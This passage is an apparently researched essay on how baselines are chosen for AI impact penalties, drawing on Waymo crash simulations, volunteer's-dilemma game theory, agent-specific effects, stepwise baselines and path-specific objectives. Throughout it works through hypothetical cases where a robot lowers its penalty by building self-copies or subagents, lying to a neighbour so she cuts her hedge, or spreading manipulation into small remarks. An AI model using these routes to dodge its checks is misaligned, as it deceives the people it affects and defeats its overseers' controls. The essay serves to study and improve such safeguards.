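Strict replay would have spoiled the experiment, because software that keeps to the speed limit reaches the junction later than a driver who was speeding, and so misses the crash by luck. The researchers therefore shifted the software's starting point so that the two vehicles would meet unless one of them took evasive action. They also assumed that the other driver wouldn't respond at all, even where the real one had braked or swerved, so the other driver's course was fixed but didn't always match the recorded one.

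As initiator, the software avoided every crash. As responder, it avoided 82% and made another 10% less severe. The remaining 8% turned out much as they had originally, and all of them involved another vehicle hitting the software's car from behind. The assumption probably matters most in these crashes, since a driver in front can do little about a vehicle behind that never brakes.

Scanlon and colleagues call the unresponsive driver a generally conservative assumption, because real drivers often do something before a collision. This is a good defence when the question is whether the software can avoid a crash without help, but not for impact penalties, where the same assumption can be both too strict and too lenient. Suppose people see a robot putting out a kitchen fire and therefore don't call the fire brigade. In the replay nobody fights the fire, and the house burns down. The robot gets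 a large penalty for saving the house, but none for needlessly wrecking the living room, because the living room burns in the baseline anyway.

A follow-up shows how much the result depends on whose behaviour is used for comparison. For *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues simulated 16 conflicts from the responder crashes, once with the Waymo software driving and once with a model of an unimpaired human who was watching the danger. Waymo left out the crashes in which the responder was hit from behind, and used the software's driving up to the start of each conflict in both simulations, so that the two differed only in how they reacted to it. The software prevented 12 of the 16 collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, while the human model prevented 10 and reduced the risk by 84%.

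If we treat these as two baselines for a world without the software, the software prevented 12 more collisions than the recorded drivers, who prevented none, and 2 more than the attentive human. The record is biased because a file of fatal crashes includes only the times people failed. The attentive-human model is biased the other way because, according to the paper, no real person is always so attentive. With only 16 cases, the margin of 2 is uncertain, but the gap of 10 between the two baselines is much larger.

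### When the record is good enough

A fixed-behaviour baseline is exact when bystanders would have acted the same way if the AI had stayed idle (in the symbols above, when π_H | π_M and π_H | ∅ are the same). Designers can sometimes know this without a model of human behaviour.

One such case is a horizon that is short compared with the time people take to notice and act. Peng and colleagues ran eight-second simulations of the same planner driving through different kinds of traffic. The rate of collisions with the planner's car was 1.53% when the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements and 1.45% with the new reacting vehicles. It was 2.33% with the fixed formula and 8.92% with a learned model that didn't update its vehicles from frame to frame. Over a few seconds, the record did about as well as the best available model and better than the others. Eight seconds is a long time at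 a junction but very little time on a snowy path, where the neighbour needs minutes to respond.

The record is also safe to use for bystanders who can observe neither the AI nor its effects. A neighbour who has never heard of the robot may still see snow on the path at seven and fetch the shovel. Armstrong and Levinstein's sealed box meets this condition until the first message leaves it, after which people are responding to something the AI did.

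Designers can also assume that other agents would have acted as recorded until that becomes implausible. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how Waymo does this to estimate what would have happened if a safety driver had not taken over from the software. Engineers first simulate only Waymo's car and check whether it overlaps with the recorded positions of other road users. If a following vehicle would have driven through the car, they also simulate that driver's response. They use a model of ordinary human behaviour for this, and *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) calls such modelling an active area of research.

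In an impact penalty, this kind of check would catch the problem in the vase example, because the human's recorded act is impossible without the machine's push. It would miss the problem in the neighbour example, because he could still sit in his kitchen while the path outside is buried, and the log doesn't show that he sat there only because he could see the robot. The designers can use the record unchanged for a neighbour who was abroad that week, but for one at the kitchen window, they have to predict what he would have done if the robot had stayed idle.

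## Letting other agents choose again

In a responsive baseline, the AI stays idle and everyone else decides again what to do, knowing that it is idle. The neighbour, for example, sees a buried path and no robot, and decides whether to shovel.

The case for predicting what people would do without the AI, instead of replaying their logged actions, is that people plan around a machine they can rely on. A household with a dependable snow robot sets the alarm later, lends its shovel to a cousin and doesn't agree a snow-clearing rota with the neighbours. If the designers remove the robot but keep the late alarm and the missing shovel, the baseline describes a situation that would last a few mornings at most before people bought shovels.

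A responsive baseline also counts influence that replay misses. If the robot threatened the boy into throwing his snowball, the broken window adds to the robot's penalty. But a window he breaks for fun also adds to the penalty, which seems harsh.

### The Lucas argument

The economist Robert Lucas made the general argument in 1976, when he criticized how other economists forecast the effects of government policy. They fitted models to past data and used them to compare new policies. Lucas objected that the patterns in the data came from people making decisions under the old policy, who would decide differently under a new one. The usual example is inflation. Past data showed low unemployment when inflation was high, as if a government could create jobs by letting prices rise. But once firms and workers expect the higher prices, they build them into wages and contracts, and the extra jobs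 don't appear.

Records of the neighbour can mislead designers in the same way. Suppose the robot has been late on 50 mornings, leaving snow on the path at seven, and the neighbour came out on one of them. A model fitted to these mornings would give q as 0.02. But snow at seven has always meant that the robot was running late. If the robot were idle for good, the same snow would mean that no robot was coming, and he might well be outside by five past seven. More such mornings wouldn't correct the estimate, because he would have a working robot on all of them.

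The remedy is to model what people want and know, and predict their behaviour from that. This is harder for designers than fitting a curve, and they can also get people's wants wrong, but it gives them a way to predict behaviour in situations nobody has recorded.

### Before and after people settle on a policy

In game theory, a policy is a player's rule for what to do in each situation. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) separates changes that happen after the players have settled on their policies from changes they know about before they do.

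In their example, half of all workers are hard-working and half are lazy. A worker knows which he is and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system then decides whether to offer him a job, based only on whether he went. Suppose somebody forces a worker to go to university and the system doesn't take this into account. His expected wellbeing is 3.5 if the system's policy is to hire graduates and −1.5 if its policy is to reject them. Either policy can be part of an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player would gain by changing only their own policy.

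Hammond and colleagues then replace the worker's choice with a lottery that sends half of all workers to university regardless of temperament, and the firm knows about the lottery before its system chooses a policy. A degree no longer shows whether somebody works hard, so the best policy is to hire everyone. Expected wellbeing is 4.25, the average of 3.5 for a hired graduate and 5 for a hired worker who skipped university. The forced worker would also benefit if the firm knew in advance that every worker had to go to university, because the system would hire them all and he would get 3.5 with no risk of −1.5.

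To compute the effect of an intervention made after the players set their policies, one solves the game and then changes an action in the solution. If the intervention comes before they set their policies, one changes the game first and then solves it. Hammond and colleagues point out that the two cases differ in what the players know when they decide, not in the order in which they move.

The snow example now has three possible baselines instead of two. Suppose the neighbour's policy is to shovel if the path is still buried at half past seven. Replay keeps his recorded action, so he stays in the kitchen. An intervention after policies are set keeps his policy, so he comes out to shovel at half past seven. An intervention before policies are set lets him choose a different one, such as getting up at six or taking turns with the woman next door.

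Whether to let other agents choose again depends largely on the kind of idleness. People keep their current policies if the robot breaks down this morning, but if nobody ever built it, they have long since settled on policies that do without it. In many cases between these two, some people know about the breakdown and others don't. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the method so that each player reacts only to the interventions he can see. The robot's owner can then make new plans on the first day, while a man who leaves for work by another gate keeps his old ones. The designers have to work out who would know what, but that is often easier than working out what people would do.

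### Several neighbours and one shovel

When there are several neighbours, each one's best decision depends on what the others will do. Diekmann (1985) analysed a game of this kind in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. In that game, one volunteer is enough to help everybody, but only those who volunteer bear the burden of helping.

Suppose n neighbours use the path. A clear path is worth b to each of them, and whoever shovels loses c in effort, where c is less than b. They decide at the same moment without consulting each other. A neighbour who shovels gets b − c, while one who stays in gets b if at least one of the others shovels and nothing otherwise.

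In the symmetric equilibrium everyone uses the same policy, which is to stay in with some probability s. The others all stay in with probability sⁿ⁻¹, so staying in is worth b(1 − sⁿ⁻¹) on average. People choose at random only if both options are worth the same to them, which requires

b − c = b(1 − sⁿ⁻¹).

It follows that sⁿ⁻¹ = c/b, and therefore s = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). Diekmann (1993) gives the same formula in other letters. Nobody clears the path if all n stay in, which happens with probability

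sⁿ = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

If shovelling costs a quarter of what a clear path is worth, the formulas give these values:

| Neighbours | Chance that each one stays in | Chance that nobody clears the path |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.21 |

A single neighbour would always shovel, since c is less than b. With more neighbours, each relies more on the others, and the chance that nobody clears the path rises towards c/b. In this equilibrium, each neighbour can expect b − c, no more than they would get by shovelling every morning.

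The path is always clear when the robot works, so the robot's impact on it equals the chance that nobody else would clear it if the robot stayed idle. This impact is 0.06 with two neighbours and 0.18 with five.

But the game has n other equilibria. In each, a different neighbour always shovels and the others never do. None of the others would gain by shovelling too, and the one who shovels would lose b − c by stopping. The path is then always clear without the robot, so the robot's impact on it is 0. Everyone is rational in both kinds of equilibrium, so assuming rational neighbours doesn't give the designers a single baseline.

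The choice of equilibrium can change what the robot does. Suppose the snow is heavy, c/b is 0.8, and there are two neighbours. In the symmetric equilibrium, nobody clears the path with probability 0.64. With the usual reward of 0.5 and β of 1, the robot would get −0.14 for going out, so it stays in its shed. In an equilibrium where one neighbour always shovels, the robot gets the full 0.5 and goes out. Hammond and colleagues give a set of answers in such cases, one for each equilibrium, and a designer could use the worst or the best of them.

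We can often make a better prediction by asking whether the neighbours have had a chance to talk. Diekmann notes that players usually can't reach the equilibria with one fixed volunteer unless they coordinate, and in an earlier paper he finds that there is a definite answer to what a rational player should do only if the players can communicate freely. People who have shared a path for twenty years without a robot have surely discussed the snow, so if the baseline is a world in which nobody built one, an impact near 0 is plausible. If the robot instead fails without warning at six in the morning, the symmetric equilibrium is the better guess.

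Neighbours can also see each other's front doors. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, shows that players who can watch each other have to decide how long to wait in the hope that somebody else goes first. The path may then be cleared at a quarter past eight, which counts as a failure if the penalty depends only on whether it is clear by eight. Neighbours could instead offer to shovel in a group chat, with only one of those who offer having to do it, but Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, found that the chance of nobody acting still rises with the size of the group.

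All of these results assume neighbours with identical motives. *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals in the laboratory volunteer less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But larger groups don't necessarily fail more often, because some people like to help. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) formed groups of two to eight and gave $10 to every member except one. If anyone gave up $1 ($4 in some sessions), the member without money received $9 ($6). Depending on the cost and on whether donors got public recognition, between 15% and 36% of people volunteered at the first possible instant, apparently because they wanted to be the one who helped. Between 17% and 42% refused even when nobody else could help.

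The eager volunteers reverse the effect of group size. They made up 22% of people in the laboratory when helping was anonymous and required little sacrifice. If the share is the same on a street with n neighbours, the chance that none of them is an eager volunteer is 0.78ⁿ, which is 0.61 for two neighbours, 0.29 for five and 0.08 for ten. If eager volunteers behave on the street as they did in the laboratory, the chance that nobody clears the path can't be higher than this, so it falls towards zero with enough neighbours, whereas it rises in the model with identical neighbours. The people who refuse matter most on a street with one neighbour, where the model predicts that the path is always cleared.

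### How much of an effect passes through other people

*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to measure how much people's responses contribute to an effect when several agents act in turn. Its main example is the treatment of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An AI recommends a treatment at each step, and a clinician can override it. If the AI had recommended something else, the patient might have survived because the other treatment was better, or because the strange recommendation would have prompted the clinician to step in.

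The method compares three worlds. In the actual world, the AI makes its original recommendation. In the alternative world, it makes a different one and everybody responds. In the mixed world, the AI's recommendation and later actions are the same as in the actual world, but the clinician does what she would have done in the alternative world. The difference in outcome between the mixed and actual worlds is the effect that passes through the clinician, called the agent-specific effect.

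In the snowy path example, the robot clears the path in the actual world. In the alternative world the robot stays idle, and the path is clear with probability q. In the mixed world the robot clears the path but the neighbour acts as if the robot were idle, so he may shovel a path that is already clear. The path is clear in both the actual and mixed worlds, so the effect that passes through the neighbour is 0, even though he is the only reason the path might be clear without the robot.

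The follow-up paper explains how to account for him. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, prove that

total effect = effect through agents − reverse effect through states.

The last term is the change in outcome from restoring the AI's original action while people go on acting as they would in the alternative world. For the path, it is 1 − q. The total effect of idling is therefore 0 − (1 − q) = q − 1, which is correct. If we instead held the neighbour to his recorded behaviour, idling would change the probability of a clear path by −1. Adding the effect that passes through him, which is 0, would still give −1 instead of q − 1. Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in one of their experiments. A designer therefore can't start with a replay baseline and correct it by adding the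 agent-specific effect.

In the sepsis simulator, other agents' responses mattered a lot. The first paper gave the AI slightly wrong beliefs about how well the drugs work, so that the clinician would have reasons to overrule it, and varied how much the clinician trusted it. Among treatments that failed, the researchers found 9,197 single decisions that, if made differently, would have raised the patient's chance of survival by at least 0.8. Even at a fairly high trust level of 0.6, close to 40% of the AI's decisions among these had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician. This effect correctly fell to zero when the clinician always followed the AI, while an older measure based on causal paths still gave a positive value.

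In one case from the second paper, a different decision by the clinician at step 10 would have saved the patient with a probability of 82%. Later responses by the clinician and the AI account for 45.6% of that effect, and changes in the patient's condition account for the other 54.4%. To divide the agents' joint effect between them, the paper uses the Shapley value, which adds the agents one by one in every possible order and averages what each contributes. These shares always add up to the joint effect, whereas effects measured one agent at a time differed from it by up to 95% across 8,728 decisions.

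Another experiment shows a danger in penalizing agents only for their shares of an effect. A language model told two simulated workers which objects to fetch and where to deliver them. When the researchers made one worker pick up the wrong object, the model responded with a new instruction. Its share of the effect was zero because it couldn't move anything itself, and the entire effect was assigned to the worker who carried out the instruction. A penalty based on such shares would miss much of the effect an AI has by giving people orders.

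These methods let people's actions respond but keep their policies fixed, so they correspond to an intervention after policies are set. They also depend on an assumption about luck that no amount of data can confirm. Suppose the neighbour comes out on 50% of mornings when the robot is idle and on 10% when it works. Today it worked and he stayed in. The records don't determine the probability that he would have come out if it had been idle. That probability is 0.4/0.9, or 44%, if he would also have come out with the robot idle on every morning when he comes out while it works. It is 0.5/0.9, or 56%, if he would have stayed in on all of those mornings.

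Triantafyllou and colleagues settle such questions by assuming that luck pushes in the same direction in every situation, which gives 44% here. This requires them to rank the possible actions. In a test with a known model, a wrong ranking could cause considerable errors, although an exactly reversed one caused fairly small errors. Mistakes of up to 0.05 in the agents' estimated behaviour also caused fairly small errors. The sepsis results held up better when the researchers varied the assumption, but both the patients and the clinician were simulated. In the snow example, the disagreement spans only eleven percentage points, which matters less than getting the 50% right.

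### Two AIs that would replace each other

The strongest objection to responsive baselines applies even if every prediction is perfect. In Stuart Armstrong's case of two AIs that would replace each other, such a baseline excuses damage as easily as useful work. Suppose two snow robots each clear the path by driving through a hedge. If either robot stayed idle, the other would flatten the same hedge, so neither is penalized for destroying it.

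If each robot takes over with probability k, each has an impact of 1 − k. Engineers work hard to bring k close to 1, because a standby machine that doesn't start is useless, whereas nobody tries to make a neighbour's q equal to 1. The problem is therefore worst in well-built systems. Replay avoids this problem because it keeps the second robot in its shed, as in the record, so the first gets the full penalty for the hedge.

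An AI can also create this situation for itself. The robot with the unhelpful neighbour, for whom q is 0.1, stays in because going out would earn it −0.4. Suppose it builds a copy that starts 95 times in 100 when the original stays idle. The path would then stay buried only if the neighbour and the copy both failed, and the probability of that is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. The robot now earns 0.455 every time it goes out. Over forty snowy mornings that comes to 18.2, so the robot gains by building the copy unless the penalty for building it is larger. Each machine is then penalised less for clearing the path, because the other would probably have cleared it anyway.

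Designers can prevent this by starting the baseline early enough. A robot that has been idle since its first day never built a copy, so the copy is missing from the baseline and the impact is 0.9 again. The trick works only if the baseline restarts with each task or step, when the copy already exists. But an AI that is penalized for its impact across many tasks also has a reason to manage its total impact. It might steer its owner towards requests that carry a low penalty, or make its surroundings more regular now so that later jobs disturb them less. An early start also doesn't help with a second robot that another company built, because that robot is in the baseline from the first day.

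Another reply is to switch off both robots in the baseline. The hedge then survives, and the pair has an impact of 1. This seems right for two copies of one program under one owner, but less clearly so for rival firms' products. Someone also has to decide which machines to switch off together. If they include every machine that might do the job, the baseline becomes a world without automation, which is far from what would happen if one robot stayed idle. Armstrong and Levinstein's Alice and Bob each assume that the other is off, which has a similar effect but causes the problem already described when they can see each other running.

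The 2018 proposal behind the stationary scheme ended with a hunch that a better formula might use something like the Shapley value. With two robots and one hedge, whichever robot is counted first flattens the hedge and the other adds nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each an impact of 0.5. The shares add up to 1, which is better than giving both robots zero. But with ten identical robots each share is only 0.1, so an AI could still reduce its own penalty by building nine copies of itself. To prevent this, the designers would have to add the copies' shares to its penalty, which requires knowing which machines it built.

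The penalty is meant to limit damage, and judging each robot only by the difference it made does this poorly, because every robot can get a penalty of zero while the hedge is still flattened. Some would say zero is the correct penalty, since this robot made no difference if the hedge was going to be flattened anyway, and would blame whoever put two such robots on the street. That is a reasonable way to judge one robot's contribution.

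The most practical reply is probably to let people choose again while keeping other machines' actions as they actually were. Agent-specific effects already allow this, since the researcher chooses whose responses count. The standby robot stays in its shed, the neighbour decides whether to shovel, and the working robot's impact on the path is 1 − q. But the penalty will be too high wherever another machine would have done the job harmlessly.

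This still leaves a gap, because a person can also serve as a backup. If the robot persuades the neighbour to promise to drive his own tractor through the hedge whenever the robot doesn't come, then on later mornings the hedge will be destroyed whether or not the robot comes. The designers can close this gap only with a baseline that begins before he made the promise.

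## Stepwise baselines and effects that pass through people

Designers have to predict more behaviour the further back a baseline starts. If the snow robot has worked on the street for three winters, an inaction baseline requires them to work out what everybody would have done over those winters if it had stayed idle. With a stepwise baseline, they only have to predict what would happen if the robot did nothing now.

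### The case for branching at every step

Predicting the near future is easier because the designers know a lot about the starting point. At seven this morning, they can find out whether the neighbour is at home and still owns a shovel. Naiff and Goel add that branching from the present replaces a counterfactual question with a causal one. Designers can stop the robot on a few mornings and watch what people do, whereas nobody can observe the three winters without the robot. The designers also avoid the regress in which people replace an idle AI with one variant after another.

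Branching late also protects changes that people have come to rely on. Suppose the robot widened the path in its first winter, and a household has since built a wheelchair ramp on the extra strip. With an inaction baseline, the wide path still counts as a deviation, so the robot could lower its penalty by narrowing the path again and leaving the ramp in a flower bed. Naiff and Goel worry that reversing old changes could cause this kind of harm. With a stepwise baseline, the wide path and the ramp are in both of the worlds being compared, so removing them would not lower the robot's penalty.

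Baselines in which the agent takes no action are still common in research on side effects, according to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), and some recent work uses the stepwise kind. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, chose it because it doesn't penalize the same action several times and never penalizes doing nothing. Their agent crosses a small board to reach a goal square. It can smash the large water vats on the board, and in some versions a person is trapped in one of them.

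In the simplest version with a trapped person, an agent without any penalty smashed the vat because it was in the agent's way, which freed the person in 98.7% of the last training rounds. With the impact penalty added, the rate fell to 0.3%. It rose to 99.8% when the researchers also rewarded the agent for improving the person's situation. On its own, the penalty had the same defect as the snow robot's penalty, and that defect is largest where people most need help.

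The trapped person in these tests never moves, so the baseline doesn't depend on anyone's decision. On a real street, people do make decisions, often long after the machine has played its part in them.

### The diseased hedge

At step 1, the robot falsely tells a neighbour that her hedge is diseased. It then goes back to clearing snow, and at step 5 she cuts the hedge down. She would never have done so without the lie. The deviation measure is 1 if the hedge is gone and 0 if it is standing.

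With an inaction baseline, the robot says nothing and the hedge survives, so the penalty is 1. With a plain stepwise baseline, the penalty is 0, because the hedge is in the same state with or without the robot's action at each step. Right after the remark, the hedge is standing whether or not the robot spoke. In the baseline for step 5, the robot is idle for that step only, and the neighbour was already persuaded by step 4, so she still cuts the hedge down.

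Krakovna and colleagues added inaction rollouts to catch delayed effects like this. In their example, the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase is still whole right after the action, and by the time it breaks, the baseline also contains a broken vase. So at the moment of the action, they compare two simulated futures, one in which the agent has put the vase on the belt and one in which it has done nothing. In both, the agent stays idle from then on.

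For the hedge, the designers simulate the street with and without the remark. The result depends on their human model, which they would usually train on records of behaviour. If the model predicts a 60% chance that the neighbour will cut the hedge after the remark and a 0% chance without it, the penalty is 0.6. This is also the average penalty under the inaction baseline, because six of every ten neighbours who hear the remark would cut their hedges. If the model treats her as inert, like the person in the vat, it predicts that the hedge will stand in both futures, and the penalty is 0.

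Later effects also get a smaller penalty. Krakovna and colleagues give the moment k steps ahead the weight (1 − γ)γᵏ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The weights add up to 1, so a permanent change that begins k steps ahead gets γᵏ of its full penalty. With γ at 0.99, the penalty for a hedge that falls four steps after the remark is 0.6 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.58. If the neighbour waits 300 steps for better weather, the penalty is 0.03. An earlier version of attainable utility compares the two futures at a single later moment and misses whatever happens after that. Designers can raise γ or look further ahead, but then they need a long prediction again, and the stepwise baseline was attractive mainly because it needed only a short one.

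The robot can also divide its influence into small portions. Suppose it makes ten remarks about brown leaves, each of which raises the chance of cutting by 0.06. If every change counts, the penalties add up to 0.6. But forecasts of human behaviour are noisy, and designers may ignore changes below 0.1 so that the robot can greet people without a penalty. All ten remarks then go unpenalized, although together they raise the chance from 0 to 0.6. An inaction baseline would penalize them, because it compares the whole series with silence, and 0.6 is far above the 0.1 threshold.

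Rollouts also leave the robot with no reason to correct itself. Krakovna described a car on a straight road with a red light and a pedestrian ahead. Once the car has accelerated, doing nothing means driving through the light and hitting the pedestrian. The rollout at the moment of acceleration includes the pedestrian's death, so the car gets that penalty whether or not it brakes later. From then on the collision is the default, so braking doesn't reduce the penalty and may even add another.

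The hedge example gives the same result. If the robot admits at step 3 that it was wrong, the chance of cutting drops from 0.6 to 0. This is another change of 0.6 from what was about to happen, so the total penalty is 1.2, twice the penalty for keeping quiet and letting the hedge be cut. With an inaction baseline, the admission would reduce the penalty to 0. Relative reachability counts only losses, so it wouldn't add the second 0.6, but it wouldn't remove the first either.

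### Stifling people or using them

The 2018 proposal that introduced the stationary scheme also describes an "iterative" scheme for worlds in which earlier actions change what is possible later. For each step t, the machine runs two simulations. In the first it follows its plan through step t and then stops, and in the second it stops one step earlier. The scheme penalizes a side effect if it appears only in the first simulation and also occurs, at the same time, when the machine carries out the whole plan.

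The last condition is meant to avoid penalizing a machine that pushes a vase off a table and then catches it. The vase would break if the machine stopped right after the push, but it never breaks under the whole plan. A car that accelerates and later brakes for the pedestrian would also avoid a penalty, provided it has its whole plan in advance. The proposal assumes that the machine predicts everything perfectly, including what other people do. The number of simulations grows with the length of the plan, but not with the number of people on the street.

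Under this scheme, the machine isn't responsible for what the human does in response to it. So the vase that the human breaks after the machine's push, a case the stationary scheme failed on, adds nothing to the machine's penalty. But the same rule sets the penalty for the hedge to 0, however accurately the designers can predict what the neighbour will do.

The proposal presents this as one side of a trade-off that may be fundamental. If a machine is penalized for everything people do because of it, it can lower its penalty by preventing them from doing anything new. A machine penalized for none of those actions can get people to do the damage, by threatening them if necessary, so the iterative scheme is safe only if nobody can be corrupted. The proposal identifies no way to distinguish a human who breaks a vase at gunpoint from one who simply felt like breaking it after the machine acted,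 without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable.

Krakovna doubted the first half of this. She argued that putting people in stasis is a very large effect, so a penalty that counts human reactions might just teach the machine to avoid undue influence, which seems good. She suggested that the real trade-off is between offsetting and manipulation. The stepwise baseline prevents offsetting but permits manipulation, while the inaction baseline does the reverse, and perhaps some combination would prevent both. The reply was that nobody knew how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without giving the machine a strong incentive to offset.

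With a responsive baseline, the window the boy breaks with his snowball adds to the robot's penalty, so the robot would benefit from frightening him indoors before he throws. If the deviation measure covers only paths and windows, frightening him adds no penalty. It adds a large one only if the measure also covers how the boy spends his morning and what he is free to do. Krakovna's reply is therefore convincing for a measure that describes people in great detail, but much less so for a simple one.

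She also pointed out that a machine has a reason to pursue its goal through effects that the penalty's model can't predict. People are probably the largest source of such effects. If the designers provide a crude human model for the penalty while the robot learns from experience how each neighbour responds to advice, the robot can find remarks that influence the neighbours but that the model predicts will have almost no effect.

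### Handing the work to a subagent

In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Stuart Armstrong makes the most general argument against the stepwise baseline. He shows that an AI can defeat every impact measure that uses the plain version of this baseline by building or starting a subagent, a second machine that pursues the same reward.

At each step, the penalty is the distance between the state that follows the AI's action and the state that would have followed a no-op. Once the subagent exists, the AI can take the no-op at every step, which makes the two states identical and the distance 0 under any distance measure. The subagent pursues the reward without restriction, except that it has to let the AI keep taking the no-op. If the world has chance events, the two states can still differ by luck, so some penalty remains, but part of it now measures only how random the world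 is.

The inaction baseline doesn't fail in this way, because no later action can alter a world in which the AI never did anything. If the deviation measure compares facts about the world, as it does with Armstrong and Levinstein's long list of variables, a change counts the same whichever machine caused it.

A reply under Armstrong's post objected that the plain stepwise baseline already misses all delayed effects, so the subagent adds no new problem. With rollouts, the AI gets a penalty when it creates a subagent, because the future with the subagent differs from the future without it. Armstrong answered that this penalty also has to be larger than the penalty for doing the job in some safer way. It may well not be, because the AI is penalized only once, at creation, and not for any later step.

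In the driving example, an AI has a further motive to build a subagent. On a winding road, a stepwise baseline with rollouts penalizes each turn of the wheel, because the car would crash if the AI did nothing. Suppose the road has twenty bends and steering through each adds 0.1 to the penalty, while building a subagent that drives the whole way adds 0.5. Building the subagent then reduces the total penalty from 2 to 0.5.

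Relative reachability and attainable utility have a further problem because they measure what the AI itself could do. Armstrong's tables in *Subagents and impact measures* show that under such measures, a subagent lets the AI become stronger, but not weaker, than the penalty should allow. Rollouts turn a restriction on what the AI is able to do into a restriction on what the subagent actually does. A snow robot penalized for gaining access to the toolshed could therefore let a second robot hold the key, as long as the second robot doesn't open the door.

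Naiff and Goel regard the subagent as a symptom of a wider problem, because an AI could instead persuade a human to do what it wants. The woman with the hedge does resemble a subagent between steps 2 and 5, because the damage is already coming and switching off the robot would not affect it.

In other respects she is a poor subagent. She may not believe the robot, and even if she does, she will cut down one hedge and go back inside, whereas a subagent would keep working towards the robot's reward despite any obstacles. Armstrong's proof also requires the AI to do nothing once it has a subagent. The snow robot still clears the path itself and gets penalties for that work, so persuading her only lets it avoid the penalty for removing the hedge.

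However, a person is harder to guard against than a second machine. Building a machine is conspicuous, so designers can forbid it or watch for it, but talking to the neighbours is part of the robot's ordinary service. People most resemble a second machine when they routinely follow an AI's instructions, as in a warehouse where a program assigns staff the items to fetch. If the program can plan a week's work in one message and then send nothing more, it nearly meets the conditions of the proof.

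### Combining baselines and changing the reward

The two baselines can't be combined simply by calculating both penalties and taking the larger, the smaller or an average, because the vase that the agent rescues from the belt and the hedge that the neighbour cuts down produce the same pair of penalties. Some time after the rescue, the inaction baseline gives a penalty of 1, because the vase would have broken, and the plain stepwise baseline gives 0. Some time after the neighbour has cut down her hedge, the penalties are again 1 and 0. A rule that uses only these two numbers has to treat both cases alike. If it penalizes both, the agent has a reason to put the vase back on the belt, and if it penalizes neither, the robot can lie about the hedge without penalty.

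Naiff and Goel discuss a compromise in which the AI plans for a fixed number of steps, and the baseline is a world in which it does nothing during all of them. If a five-step window begins with the robot's remark, it includes the fall of the hedge, and the robot gets credit for admitting its mistake at step 3. A three-step window ends before the damage occurs. The robot would still have a reason to undo its useful work within the window. Naiff and Goel think this may be tolerable over short periods, when few people have had time to build on that work.

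The main difference between the vase and the hedge is that somebody asked the agent to save the vase. In 2020 Krakovna proposed leaving that distinction to the task reward and going back to the inaction baseline. The designers reward the agent at every step at which the vase is whole, instead of once for lifting it off the belt. If the reward is 1 per step and the penalty is less than that, the agent scores lower if it puts the vase back. Nobody rewards the robot for a missing hedge, so that penalty still applies, and the robot does best by telling the truth or correcting itself in time.

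This is probably the best of the repairs to the baseline, and it requires designers to specify what the finished task looks like, which they ought to know anyway. But they again have to predict what people would have done over the whole period. The inaction baseline also brings back the danger of reversing old changes, since the reward protects only those that belong to the task. If the neighbour has put up a greenhouse where the hedge stood, the robot can lower its penalty by talking her into replanting the hedge.

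For cases where designers can't rewrite the reward, Krakovna suggested restarting the inaction baseline each time the agent receives a reward, provided that rewards are rare and come only for completed work. Suppose the robot gets its reward of 0.5 for the clear path at step 3. The new baseline then begins with a neighbour who already believes that her hedge is diseased, so when she cuts it down at step 5, the penalty is 0. The method therefore still needs a rollout at every restart. A rollout with a good human model would add the missing 0.6, but if the model is poor, the robot could avoid the penalty by doing all its persuading just before it receives a reward.

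### Removing the motive to influence people

The repairs so far try to penalize an AI for what people do in response to it. Designers can instead arrange the reward so that the AI gains nothing by influencing people. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) divides the world into an ordinary part and a "delicate" part, such as people's political beliefs. A part is delicate if designers would struggle to say what state it should be in and deliberate manipulation could easily do harm there.

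The AI then gets credit only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. To score an action, the designers calculate what the reward would be if the AI took that action but the delicate part developed as it would under some default action. Since nothing the AI does to the delicate part can raise this score, the AI has no incentive to control that part.

Suppose the hedge slows the robot down, and a morning's work earns 0.5 with the hedge and 0.9 without it. With an ordinary reward, the false remark is worth 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.24 to the robot. If the designers treat the neighbour's beliefs as delicate and silence as the default, they calculate the reward as if she had never heard the remark and the hedge were still standing. The remark is then worth nothing, so the robot has no reason to lie.

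In the paper's first test, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushed the person in and earned 10. An agent with the path-specific objective took the long route. When the researchers made its actions random one time in ten, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short route. It adapts to a change in people's situation without trying to cause one.

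The second test shows where the method stops working. Simulated users of a recommendation system grew more interested in whatever topics it showed them. The path-specific objective slowed this change in their tastes with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations changed users' tastes somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster because they kept repeating the same topics. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate part to be stable, meaning that actions chosen without any motive to change it are unlikely to do harm. They note that a single bad example can prove a system unstable, but there is no comparable way to prove stability. A robot with no motive to mislead the neighbour could still misidentify a plant disease, and she would lose her hedge without the robot's objective counting the loss.

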